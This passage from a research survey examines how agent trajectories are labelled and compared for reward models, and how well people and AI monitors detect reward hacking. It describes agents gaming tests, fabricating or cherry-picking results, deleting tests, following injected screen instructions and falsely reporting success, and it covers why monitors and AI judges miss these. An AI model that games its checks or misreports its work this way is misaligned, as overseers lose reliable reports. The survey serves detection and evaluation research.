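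Failed runs had a higher share of wrong steps on all four benchmarks. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that failures come from accumulated mistakes rather than one wrong action, but their labels can't support that conclusion because the carry-forward rule turns a single early mistake into many labels of −1. On HotpotQA and GAIA, a large share of the first errors came at step 1, often because of a badly formed tool call, and every dependent step after that counted as wrong too.

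Averaging step labels also favors agents that give up. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models, yet had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. An agent that takes three correct steps and quits scores 100%, while one that takes ten correct steps, makes a mistake and then takes four more wrong steps as a result scores 67%, even if it came much closer to finishing. Counting correct steps instead favors long runs.

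### What step labels add to a verdict on the run

Step labels may still help in choosing among several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues tested this with eight attempts at each GAIA task, using AI models for all the rating. In the simplest method, the rater gave each run a yes-or-no verdict and the researchers took the first run judged successful. A second method used only the step labels and took the run with the highest share of steps labeled correct. A third used the verdicts to eliminate some runs and the step labels to choose among those that remained.

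| AI rater | Verdict alone | Share of correct steps alone | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the verdict helped with all five raters, but the gains are uncertain because the test seems to have been small. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests 53 tasks, so a gain of 1.9 points amounts to one task. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 49.1% without any rater, and at least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4% of tasks.

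The rater gave its yes-or-no verdict after reading the whole trajectory, so the verdict is a form of episode-level feedback. However, it cannot rank two runs that both pass. Having a rater compare the passing runs with each other might have produced the same gains without any step labels.

Without the carry-forward rule, raters judged each step on its own. The combined method's score then fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the plain version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only when a rater can reliably follow a chain of errors.

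In a different kind of test, the rater chooses between two possible next actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such cases, each with the history of a run, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. In one case, a user wants some files copied to another folder. The wrong action passes full file paths to a copying tool that works only inside the current folder, and the correct action changes folder first. AI models made most of the labels. A case was included automatically only if three models agreed, and people checked some of the disputed cases. Human judgement matched the models' on 96% of a sample of 100 cases.

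Three reward models built for mathematics, including one from the Math-Shepherd project, picked the correct action 51% to 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These models were small, and general models of similar size did about as badly, so the result is weak evidence that mathematical step labels fail to carry over to agents. Claude 4.5 Haiku reached 75.1%. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 78.6% after training on tool-use cases, which suggests that small models can judge tool calls, although its training cases came from two of the four benchmarks behind the test.

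### "Correct" and "aligned"

A rater can also ask whether an action is one the user would want the agent to take at all. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built MisActBench around this question. Three annotators judged each of 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, and not some other instruction, such as one planted on a web page.
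- It has no unauthorized or undesired consequences.
- One can reasonably see it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action can be aligned even if it is inefficient or fails. Annotators labeled 1,264 actions as aligned and 1,000 as misaligned. Of the misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions on the screen, 210 caused unintended harm and 228 were merely irrelevant. Agreement among the annotators was 0.84 by Fleiss' kappa, which can be used with more than two raters.

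That is higher than the 0.767 for correctness, though the two figures come from different data and different sets of labels. Part of the difference probably arose because one annotator for Ning and colleagues first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Fan and colleagues might have called many of these neutral, the label that AI raters found hardest to assign. The Youtu-Agent Team likewise left most redundant actions out of *CUARewardBench* because annotators had trouble identifying them reliably.

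The misaligned actions were also more conspicuous than most mistakes. The researchers took some from runs in which an attack had succeeded, and created others by inserting harmful detours into ordinary runs. In one example, an agent extracts the subtitles from a video as asked, then deletes the video. Planting such actions was reasonable because serious accidents are rare in normal use, but agreement on them tells us little about how well people would agree on the subtler cases that agents produce unprompted.

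Under the guidelines, annotators were to prefer "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's goal, and to use "ambiguous" sparingly. These rules settled many of the remaining doubts in advance. Such a default makes raters more consistent but no better at spotting problems. Annotators still disagreed, mostly about how serious a harm was.

People may also find it easier to say whether an action is dangerous than how much good it did. The results of *AgentBoundary* (2026) fit this idea. People rated agents from 0 to 3 on helpfulness and on the riskiness of their tool calls, and repeated ratings matched exactly 91.5% of the time for risk but only 49.6% for helpfulness. These figures are not corrected for chance, so the risk ratings would often match anyway if most of the calls were harmless.

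Rating whether a step is "aligned" doesn't measure competence. A rater using Ning and colleagues' conditions would probably accept every step of the kettle run, including the mistaken offer of a refund, since each was a genuine attempt to help the customer. Rating whether a step is "correct" would catch that mistake but not record its severity. Misreading a date and deleting a customer database both get −1, so a developer who trains on the labels would penalize both equally.

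Specification gaming fits neither scheme well. An agent that hard-codes one leap day to make the tests pass is working on the assigned task, isn't following anyone else's instructions and has done no damage that the owner would notice right away. The default would push a hesitant rater toward "aligned". Raters judging correctness can mark the edit wrong, but only if they see that it doesn't solve the real problem. Ning and colleagues report that every misaligned action they found fit one of their three categories, none of which describes cheating at the task itself. This is unsurprising because they collected their examples from attacks and planted detours.

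When labeling an action, the annotators could also see the screen immediately after it, whereas the automatic detectors that MisActBench tests must decide before the action is taken.

### Where one step ends

These figures all depend on how the researchers divided a run into steps, and there is no agreed way to divide one. In *AgentProcessBench*, a step is a message, while Zhao and colleagues define it as a turn containing one piece of reasoning and one action. For an agent operating a computer, a step may be a single click.

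*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for labeling the steps in agents' runs. The tool reads six formats for recording runs. Each format has its own kinds of step, and in four of the six, steps can contain other steps. The tool displays the levels that a format records and does not impose its own unit. To avoid labeling the same work twice, it leaves steps that contain finer steps unselected.

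The researchers illustrate the problem with a run in which a coordinating agent passes questions to two workers. The coordinator asks one worker to confirm that a certain man was an actor. In one cycle of its reply, the worker reasons that the man was a software engineer but then answers "yes". The final answer to the user is correct. A rater could easily approve the worker's reply when judging it as a single step, but would find the contradiction when rating each cycle. A rater who judged only the final answer would also miss eight wasted search cycles in the same run.

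A single message can contain several actions. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a shop's agent that lists the available colors and asks the customer to choose one in the same reply. An action can also take several messages; several database lookups, for instance, may together amount to one action of gathering records. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person who marked what an agent was doing in 56 steps found an average of 2.34 separate behaviors per step. An AI model found an average of 2.50, but the two often disagreed about what the behaviors were. Even when their labels were sorted into broad groups, the labels for a step overlapped by only about a third.

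High agreement doesn't show that researchers have chosen the right unit or the right labels. Li, Li and Cheng had an AI model annotate 32 customer-service runs twice, in isolation, using 24 types of action. The two sets of annotations had an overlap of 0.982, on a scale where 1 is identical. When the researchers merged all 24 types into one, the overlap rose to 0.986, although the single label no longer distinguished one action from another. *Annotrace* reports 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, but this is also agreement between AI annotators (two models), and it covers only 22 answers.

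The definition of a step can change an agent's score even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose an agent makes five correct lookups in one message and then issues one wrong refund in the next. If each tool call is a step, 83% of its steps are correct. If each message is a step, 50% are.

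## Comparing whole trajectories

A rater who compares two whole runs only has to say which is better, not decide where one step ends and the next begins. Training turns many such choices into a reward. The usual method is older than language-model agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

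### From choices to rewards

The method trains a reward model, which assigns a reward $\hat r_t$ to each step $t$. Nobody tells the model the true rewards. It has to find rewards that would explain the raters' choices, on the assumption that people tend to choose the run with the higher total. For runs A and B, the predicted probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{A}\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{A}\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{B}\big)}$$

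This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Take again the two attempts to fix a booking program, in which run A adds the leap-year rule and run B accepts only the one leap day in the tests. Suppose a partly trained reward model gives these rewards:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
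|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the date check | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2. Opens the check and its tests | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3. Edits the check | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 4. Runs the tests | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5. Reports to the owner | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The predicted probability that a rater chooses A is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}) = 0.82$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the rater chooses A and 1.70 if they choose B, so a surprising choice changes the rewards much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers 0.82 to 0.79. A reward model can also score a run as a whole, and that score replaces the sum.

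The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing samples of its latest behavior. With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed.

In a variant with simulated raters, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As a result, the reward model for Pong sometimes learned only part of the goal, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made the rallies very long.

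### Why the raters saw short clips

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues instead showed raters two clips of one to two seconds each, and the raters usually answered within three to five seconds. This let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier researchers, using less than ten times as much human time.

Clips can also be too short. Raters needed a moment to understand what was happening, and after that, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which rating time grew proportionally. Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. In the game Q*bert, agents trained on human choices never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the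 game are confusing.

For language-model agents, longer segments are probably better on balance. A person can see at a glance that a robot is falling over, but may have to read earlier steps for several minutes to understand one command in a coding session.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the reward function ambiguous. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same, but it can reverse what the agent should do. For example, an agent that loses one point per step should finish quickly, but if two points are added to every step, it should never finish. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all episodes the same length, though they stated a different reason for doing so.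 Comparisons between whole runs of different lengths can resolve the ambiguity, because the added amount changes the longer run's total by more.

### What a choice expresses

The formula assumes that people prefer whichever segment collected more reward, a quantity that Knox and colleagues call *partial return*. They argue that people instead judge how far the behavior fell short of the best available, or its *regret*:

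$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from situation $s_t$ onward, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the most it could expect if it first takes action $a_t$. Each action adds to regret the amount by which it lowers the reward the agent could expect, so the best action adds nothing. When outcomes don't depend on chance, the sum simplifies to the best total available at the start, minus the reward collected, minus the best total still available at the end.

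One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds from safety toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 1 point for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

| | Speeding toward the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | 0 | −1 |
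| Best total available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − 0 + 100 = 100 | −1 + 1 − 0 = 0 |

Partial return favors the first clip, since the crash hasn't happened yet. Regret favors the second, as most people presumably would.

To test whether regret or partial return better fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate both quantities for each route. Over 1,812 choices by 50 people, the prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was about 57% under the regret model and 54% under the partial-return model. So regret describes people better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The rewards learned under either assumption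 led to near-optimal driving when there were many comparisons, but regret succeeded more often when there were few.

The dispute matters less for whole runs. The two readings always agree if both runs start from the same situation, continue to the end, and involve no chance. Two attempts by an agent at the same task often nearly meet these conditions.

The main exception is luck. Suppose two customers are named Lee, and an agent correctly guesses which one wants a refund. In another run it asks, and the customer never replies. The lucky guess has the higher partial return, but asking has the lower regret. Raters who judge by results are therefore a concern for developers who want careful agents.

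Other proposed readings of a rater's choice also count what the rater expects to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a choice reflects the reward so far plus the value the rater places on the situation at the end. A rater may therefore choose a half-finished plan because they wrongly believe it will work. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model somewhere between partial return and regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but training assumes they choose by reward. Training then learns each step's *advantage*, $Q^* - V^*$, which already takes the step's expected consequences into account, rather than its reward.

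Developers can also influence which reading people use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by partial return or by regret, and people's choices then closely followed the reading they had learned. When people had to apply the training to a new task, the effect disappeared, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some readings and settings.

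*PADMÉ* (2026) instructs annotators to compare two agent conversations on a single named criterion and ignore everything else, so they may prefer a run that fails the task. They also record whether their choice is a guess, a leaning or a certainty.

### Judging a turn without knowing what follows

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that people should compare whole conversations because they cannot judge a turn without seeing how the conversation unfolds. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks the information to answer well, asking the user for details may be better. They argue that a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake when it is part of a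 good strategy.

This argument applies to foresight ratings, not to step labels in general. *AgentProcessBench* had experts label individual steps with the complete trajectory in view, so they could see whether a question had helped. Raters can also sometimes judge a step well in foresight. If the records show two customers named Lee, a rater can approve of the agent's question before anyone answers it.

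Lang and colleagues tested their view by training small language models to play a teacher in conversations with a simulated student. No people took part. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, made the choices, following a description of good teaching. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- a choice between two replies at a single turn, based on their likely effect on the conversation
- a choice between two replies after continuing the conversation to its end from each
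- a choice between two whole conversations

Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 conversations from each trained teacher. When both teachers learned through a reward model, the one trained on whole conversations beat the one trained on single turns in 54.8% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82.0% at 3 billion. A new method that learned from the choices without a reward model raised these figures to 72.3% and 95.1%, but part of that gain came from the method rather than the kind of feedback.

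Continuing the conversation before choosing between replies did not solve the problem. In a separate test with a smaller AI judge, the teacher trained this way won 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on single turns and 40.8% against the one trained on whole conversations. Lang and colleagues point out that a prediction of where a reply will lead becomes outdated as the teacher's behavior changes during training. Step ratings made in hindsight could have the same weakness, because they describe what followed when an earlier version of the agent took the step.

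The test favored whole-conversation feedback in one respect, because the same AI model that chose between whole conversations for training also judged whole conversations at the end. The results therefore show that training on a judgement improves performance on that judgement, but they don't show whether people give better feedback on conversations than on turns.

In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. A program chose between pairs of sales using their known prices. Training on these choices gave an average price score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training on the price itself. This is a good result for comparisons, because a choice between two sales contains less information than their prices. But the choices depended on price alone, like an outcome check, so a dealer who lied to the customer would have won the comparison if the lie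 raised the price.

### When people rate both turns and conversations

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the two kinds of rating directly, with people doing the rating. Crowdworkers chatted with chatbots for six turns on each side. Some chose between two bots' replies at every turn, and others compared finished conversations. In a third setup, workers rated a single bot after each reply and again at the end. The researchers measured how often each method favored BlenderBot3B, the bot they expected to be better, over three alternatives. These are the results for the question about overall preference:

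| Difference between the bots | Choice at every turn | Choice between conversations | Rating of each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Choosing at every turn worked very well against a bot with no training on dialogue, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading a finished one. Judgements of whole conversations did slightly better when the difference was subtle. The two methods based on choices each took about six hours of work per comparison.

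The figures for choices at every turn also depend on how the researchers counted. They ignored the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the bot chosen on more of the remaining turns. Counting all turns equally would lower the figures from 74%, 49% and 93% to 63%, 48% and 80%.

Choosing at every turn also can't show what a whole conversation with either bot would have been like. The reply that a worker chose became part of the conversation, and both bots continued from there, whichever one had written it. For agents, the same procedure would hide any problem that builds up over many steps, because the rater would keep steering the run away from it.

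Workers' final ratings followed their ratings of later replies more closely than those of earlier ones, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a possible recency bias. The later replies may also have revealed more about the bot, since the first few were mostly greetings.

### People judging whole agent runs

In *AgentRewardBench*, six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, which, unlike casual chat, have a task to complete. A second expert also labeled some of the runs, and the two labels agreed on success in 89.3% of those. If both experts judged about 42% of the runs successful, as the published success rate suggests, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78. That is close to the 0.767 for step labels in *AgentProcessBench*, so people seem to agree about equally well on steps and on whole runs, at least when the question about the run is simple.

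The benchmarks' own outcome checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One check rejected a full sentence naming the right national park because it required the park's name alone. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, the checks passed 29.5% of runs by the model Qwen2.5-VL and 25.6% of runs by GPT-4o, while experts judged 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's runs and 42.3% of GPT-4o's successful.

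AI judges erred in the other direction. None of the 12 that the researchers tested, all built on models from early 2025 or before, achieved a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

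Reading the trajectory can also help a person explain a bad result. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently graded 100 runs of tool-using agents as pass or fail. They started from unexpected differences in the final database and traced the causes back through each run.

People also agree fairly well when choosing between two runs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories. AI judges labeled them, and two people independently checked 291. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers had already discarded pairs on which the AI judges remained unsure or inconsistent.

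The best AI judge agreed with the labels on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply on long inputs, and several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. Reading two long runs at once may be part of the difficulty, since models that scored each run separately lost accuracy more gradually.

### What a choice leaves out

A rater who chooses between two runs doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. When a rater chooses run A of the leap-year fix, training raises the reward of each of its five steps by the same amount and lowers the reward of each of run B's steps by that amount. The changes cancel for the first two steps, which are the same in both runs. But training penalizes run B's bad edit, harmless test run and misleading message equally. Comparisons with other runs can help to distinguish these steps, though how much a model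 can learn from one verdict per episode depends on the training method.

A rater must also combine everything in the run into one answer. *AgentRewardBench* asked about side effects separately from task success, so a rater could mark an agent down for buying several unwanted products along with the right one. In a comparison, the rater has to decide whether that run is better than one in which the agent bought nothing, and the recorded choice doesn't show how the rater weighed the two faults.

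A good ending can lead a rater to overlook serious errors earlier in a run. An agent might delete a customer's records, restore most of them and finish with a clear, polite summary. A rater who gives more weight to the end, as the workers in the chatbot study may have done, could prefer this run to an uneventful one with a clumsier summary. AI judges can make the opposite mistake. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if many helpful turns came before it. The judges also tended to favor runs with unnecessary tool calls, so an agent trained on their choices could learn to make such calls.

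Finally, comparisons can't penalize a form of gaming that both runs share. Suppose two runs special-case the same leap day, and one has a clearer final message. Any penalty for the special-casing would lower both totals equally and cancel out, so the rater's choice gives the reward model information only about the message. Seeing the runs side by side may help the rater notice the trick, but neither choosing a run nor calling them equal penalizes it.

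When both runs in a pair game the task, the rater has no honest run to prefer, and this happens more often as gaming spreads. If a share $g$ of runs use the same trick, a random pair contains exactly one such run with probability $2g(1-g)$. Only these pairs can be used to train the model to prefer honest work. They make up half of all pairs when half of the runs use the trick, but only about 2% when 99% do. A separate pass-or-fail verdict on each run would let the rater reject both runs in a pair.

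## How well gaming is spotted and located

A rater can judge whether a run contains any gaming (*detection*) or identify the steps where it occurs (*localization*). Raters need only detection to give a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole run, but they need localization to label individual steps. Raters choosing between two runs are not directly asked to do either. They may notice that the agent cheated in one run and still prefer that run, or they may prefer the honest run for an unrelated reason.

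A rater can detect gaming without locating the step where it occurs. In aggregate gaming, each step would be acceptable alone, so a rater can be right about the run and have no single step to name. A rater can also detect gaming but attribute it to the wrong step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI detector that searched saved versions of a model for the point in training where the model began to game its reward. In one case the detector recognized the gaming in the final version but named that version as the starting point, because it had inspected too few earlier ones. A rater who skims the middle of a long run could make the same mistake.

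### One command among hundreds

HackBench, which Li and colleagues built for their study of research agents, tests how well an AI model can locate gaming within a run. It contains 169 runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every run contains gaming. The model reads the whole trajectory, in which each command is numbered and counts as one step, and returns the numbers of the commands that make up the hack.

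Only 41 of the runs contain natural hacks. In early trials, agents rarely gamed a task when the instructions prohibited it, and the hacks that did occur were of few types, such as fabricated results and cherry-picked random seeds. For the other 128 runs, the researchers had the model GLM-5.2 insert hacking commands into real trajectories and change the later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the models' disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol screened runs for possible natural hacks, which people then audited. The benchmark therefore omits any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, so the ones it includes may be easier than average for a model to find.

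| Per run | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 1.06 million | 1.12 million | 3.83 million |
| Commands | 264 | 358 | 1,901 |
| Hacking commands | 1 | 7.8 | 383 |
| Hacking share of commands | 0.6% | 4.4% | 31.5% |

Overall agreement on step labels is weak evidence of whether raters would catch gaming. In a run with 264 commands and one hack, a rater who approves everything labels 99.6% of the commands correctly. The experts who labeled *AgentProcessBench* agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they could have reached a similar figure while missing every hack of this kind.

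Li and colleagues instead use three measures that ignore the commands everyone correctly leaves alone. If $H$ is the set of true hacking commands and $\hat H$ is the set that the model names, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat H \cap H|}{|\hat H|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat H \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

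Precision is the share of the commands flagged by the model that are hacking, and recall is the share of the hacking commands that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only when both are high. For example, if a run has one hacking command and the model flags it along with two that are not hacking, recall is 1, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
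| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

These are the three best and the worst of the eight models tested. The worst was the model that had planted the artificial hacks. The researchers calculated each measure for every run and then averaged the results, so the average F1 can be lower than both other averages.

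The scoring is strict because a model gets no credit for naming the command just after the hack, even though that answer would lead a human investigator almost to the right place. The test is lenient in another way, because it includes no honest runs and so doesn't measure how often a model would accuse an honest agent.

At least half of the runs have exactly one hacking command, and a rater who judges each command separately may miss it. Li and colleagues describe such a hack as something that "looks like ordinary progress at the level of individual actions". In one of their categories, the agent omits unfavorable results. For example, it might report the score of its best checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Many researchers do this legitimately, and it is gaming here only because the task required the final checkpoint. In another category, the agent fits its predictions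 to something it knows about the test data. The command that adjusts the predictions may look like a sensible correction to anyone who doesn't know where the agent got the information.

Such hacks are context-dependent gaming, because the evidence is in the instructions or in another part of the run. A rater therefore has to read more than the hacking commands they should mark. HackBench doesn't measure what share of its hacks a rater could recognize from the command alone, because the models were always given the whole run. Even with the whole run, the best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average run.

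### Hacks that people checked

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) focuses on detecting gaming. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 coding sessions, 268 with gaming and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every session, including the user's messages and the tools' outputs, and the sessions average about 26 messages. Three software engineers independently judged whether each session contained a hack, what type it was, how realistic it seemed and how hard it was to detect.

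The engineers' agreement (kappa) was 0.776 on whether there was a hack and 0.820 on its type, about the same as for the step labels in *AgentProcessBench*. They accepted about 81% of the sessions. They rejected more in the subjective categories, such as *complexity gaming*, where code is needlessly inefficient or convoluted, and *runtime manipulation*, where the agent changes the state of a running program to influence its tests. Complexity gaming is understandably hard to judge, since bad code is often not an attempt to game anything. On average, the engineers rated the difficulty of detection at 2.5 out of 5, between a hack that takes a few minutes to find and one that takes about 15.

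These results probably overstate how well people spot hacks. Automatic checks favored sessions with detectable hacks before the engineers saw any, and the researchers later removed the sessions that the engineers rejected. A hack that nobody recognized therefore had little chance of staying in the dataset. TRACE shows that people agree fairly well about the hacks they can recognize, but not how many they would miss. Deshpande and colleagues also report that people did well both on mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, and on hacks that can be recognized only by understanding what the user wanted. But the answer key was based on human judgements, which gives people an advantage in that comparison.

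The researchers then gave the sessions to six AI models, either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. They scored detection by averaging the F1 for hacked sessions and the F1 for honest ones. A model that called every session honest would score about 33%. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on sessions given one at a time and 63% on sessions given in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest sessions when given one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points in groups of ten.

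This gives some support to letting raters see several runs together, as they do when they choose between two. But the TRACE test only partly resembles such a choice, because each session had its own scenario instead of being another attempt at the same task, and the models had to judge every session rather than pick the best. The models' descriptions of the hacks also became more accurate as the share of honest sessions in a group rose from 25% to 90%. Seeing runs together may therefore help least when gaming is common, which is also when choices between runs do least to discourage it.

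A person could also make some of the models' mistakes. The models excused some hacks because the user in the session had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about its shortcut, and they dismissed others as poor engineering. All six models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### What the human labels cover

TRACE's hacks are artificial. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for natural ones and published them in MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them. They confirmed 1,014 as benign and found behavior of concern in 1,676, but METR had instructed the model to misbehave in 1,505 of those. Only 103 transcripts showed reward hacking without such an instruction.

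METR found these hacks by searching for unusual scores, keywords such as "exploit" and "hack", and transcripts that a model had flagged. A person then reviewed each candidate. The 8,229 transcripts that nobody reviewed in full count as benign, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of confirmed natural hacks. The search may therefore have missed many hacks, although some of these transcripts may show other behavior, such as giving up early.

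The best AI monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking on the reviewed transcripts. This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen hacked run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. When set to flag 5% of the benign runs, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad ones. How useful this is depends on how common gaming is. If 100 of 10,000 runs are hacked, such a monitor catches about 85 of them and also flags 495 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in seven is hacked. METR therefore considers these monitors useful where people have time to review the false alarms. Since MALT labels runs rather than steps, its results don't show how well a monitor would locate the gaming within a run.

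*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets into one format, with each response labeled either hack or clean. The main test used six of them. People had checked the labels in only two, TRACE and MALT. The other four relied on an AI judge or a fixed rule, or had no check. The four strongest models that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT than on the other four. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, was 96.1% accurate on the other four but 80.2% accurate on TRACE and MALT, and most of the extra errors were missed hacks.

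The data don't show whether people notice hacks that automatic labels overlook, because TRACE and MALT are also the only two of the six datasets with multi-turn tool use. Quan and colleagues add that noisy labels can make a dataset look harder than it is. They also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 MALT runs they had selected. A typical HackBench run is several times longer than that limit.

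Detection scores also depend on the test's setup. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged 82.5% of the TRACE and MALT runs correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right on at least about 68% of TRACE. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's score of 45% on the same sessions when it saw each one on its own. The two studies gave the models different instructions and scored them differently, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

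Raters also need to know whether an unsuccessful attempt counts. An agent that deletes a failing test has attempted a shortcut, even if another test then fails and the agent earns no reward. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this issue in *HACKTRACE*, using 173,561 short coding runs by a small model, mostly labeled by an AI judge. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits identified attempts poorly, with AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650 (0.5 is chance). Detectors trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. People audited 305 of the runs with help from an AI model and agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of them.

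Human raters could also answer this question differently depending on the feedback format. A rater who labels each step will probably mark the deletion as wrong whatever happens next. If the run fails, a rater who gives one verdict on the whole run may record only the failure, and the training data would then not label the attempt as gaming.

### Evidence outside the transcript

The richest human labels of gaming by agents come from Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*. Three annotators independently reviewed each of 456 runs from three public benchmarks, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. They found 419 separate exploits in 314 of the runs. These figures don't show how common gaming is, because some of the exploits came from agents prompted to cheat.

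The annotators also marked where each exploit began and where it first succeeded. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The agents usually did legitimate work first, so a rater who checked only the opening and the final answer would have missed many exploits.

To settle the labels, the annotators drew on more than transcripts:

- The transcript shows what the agent tried.
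- The grader's source code shows which attempts could affect the score.
- The record of the outcome shows whether an attempt did affect it.
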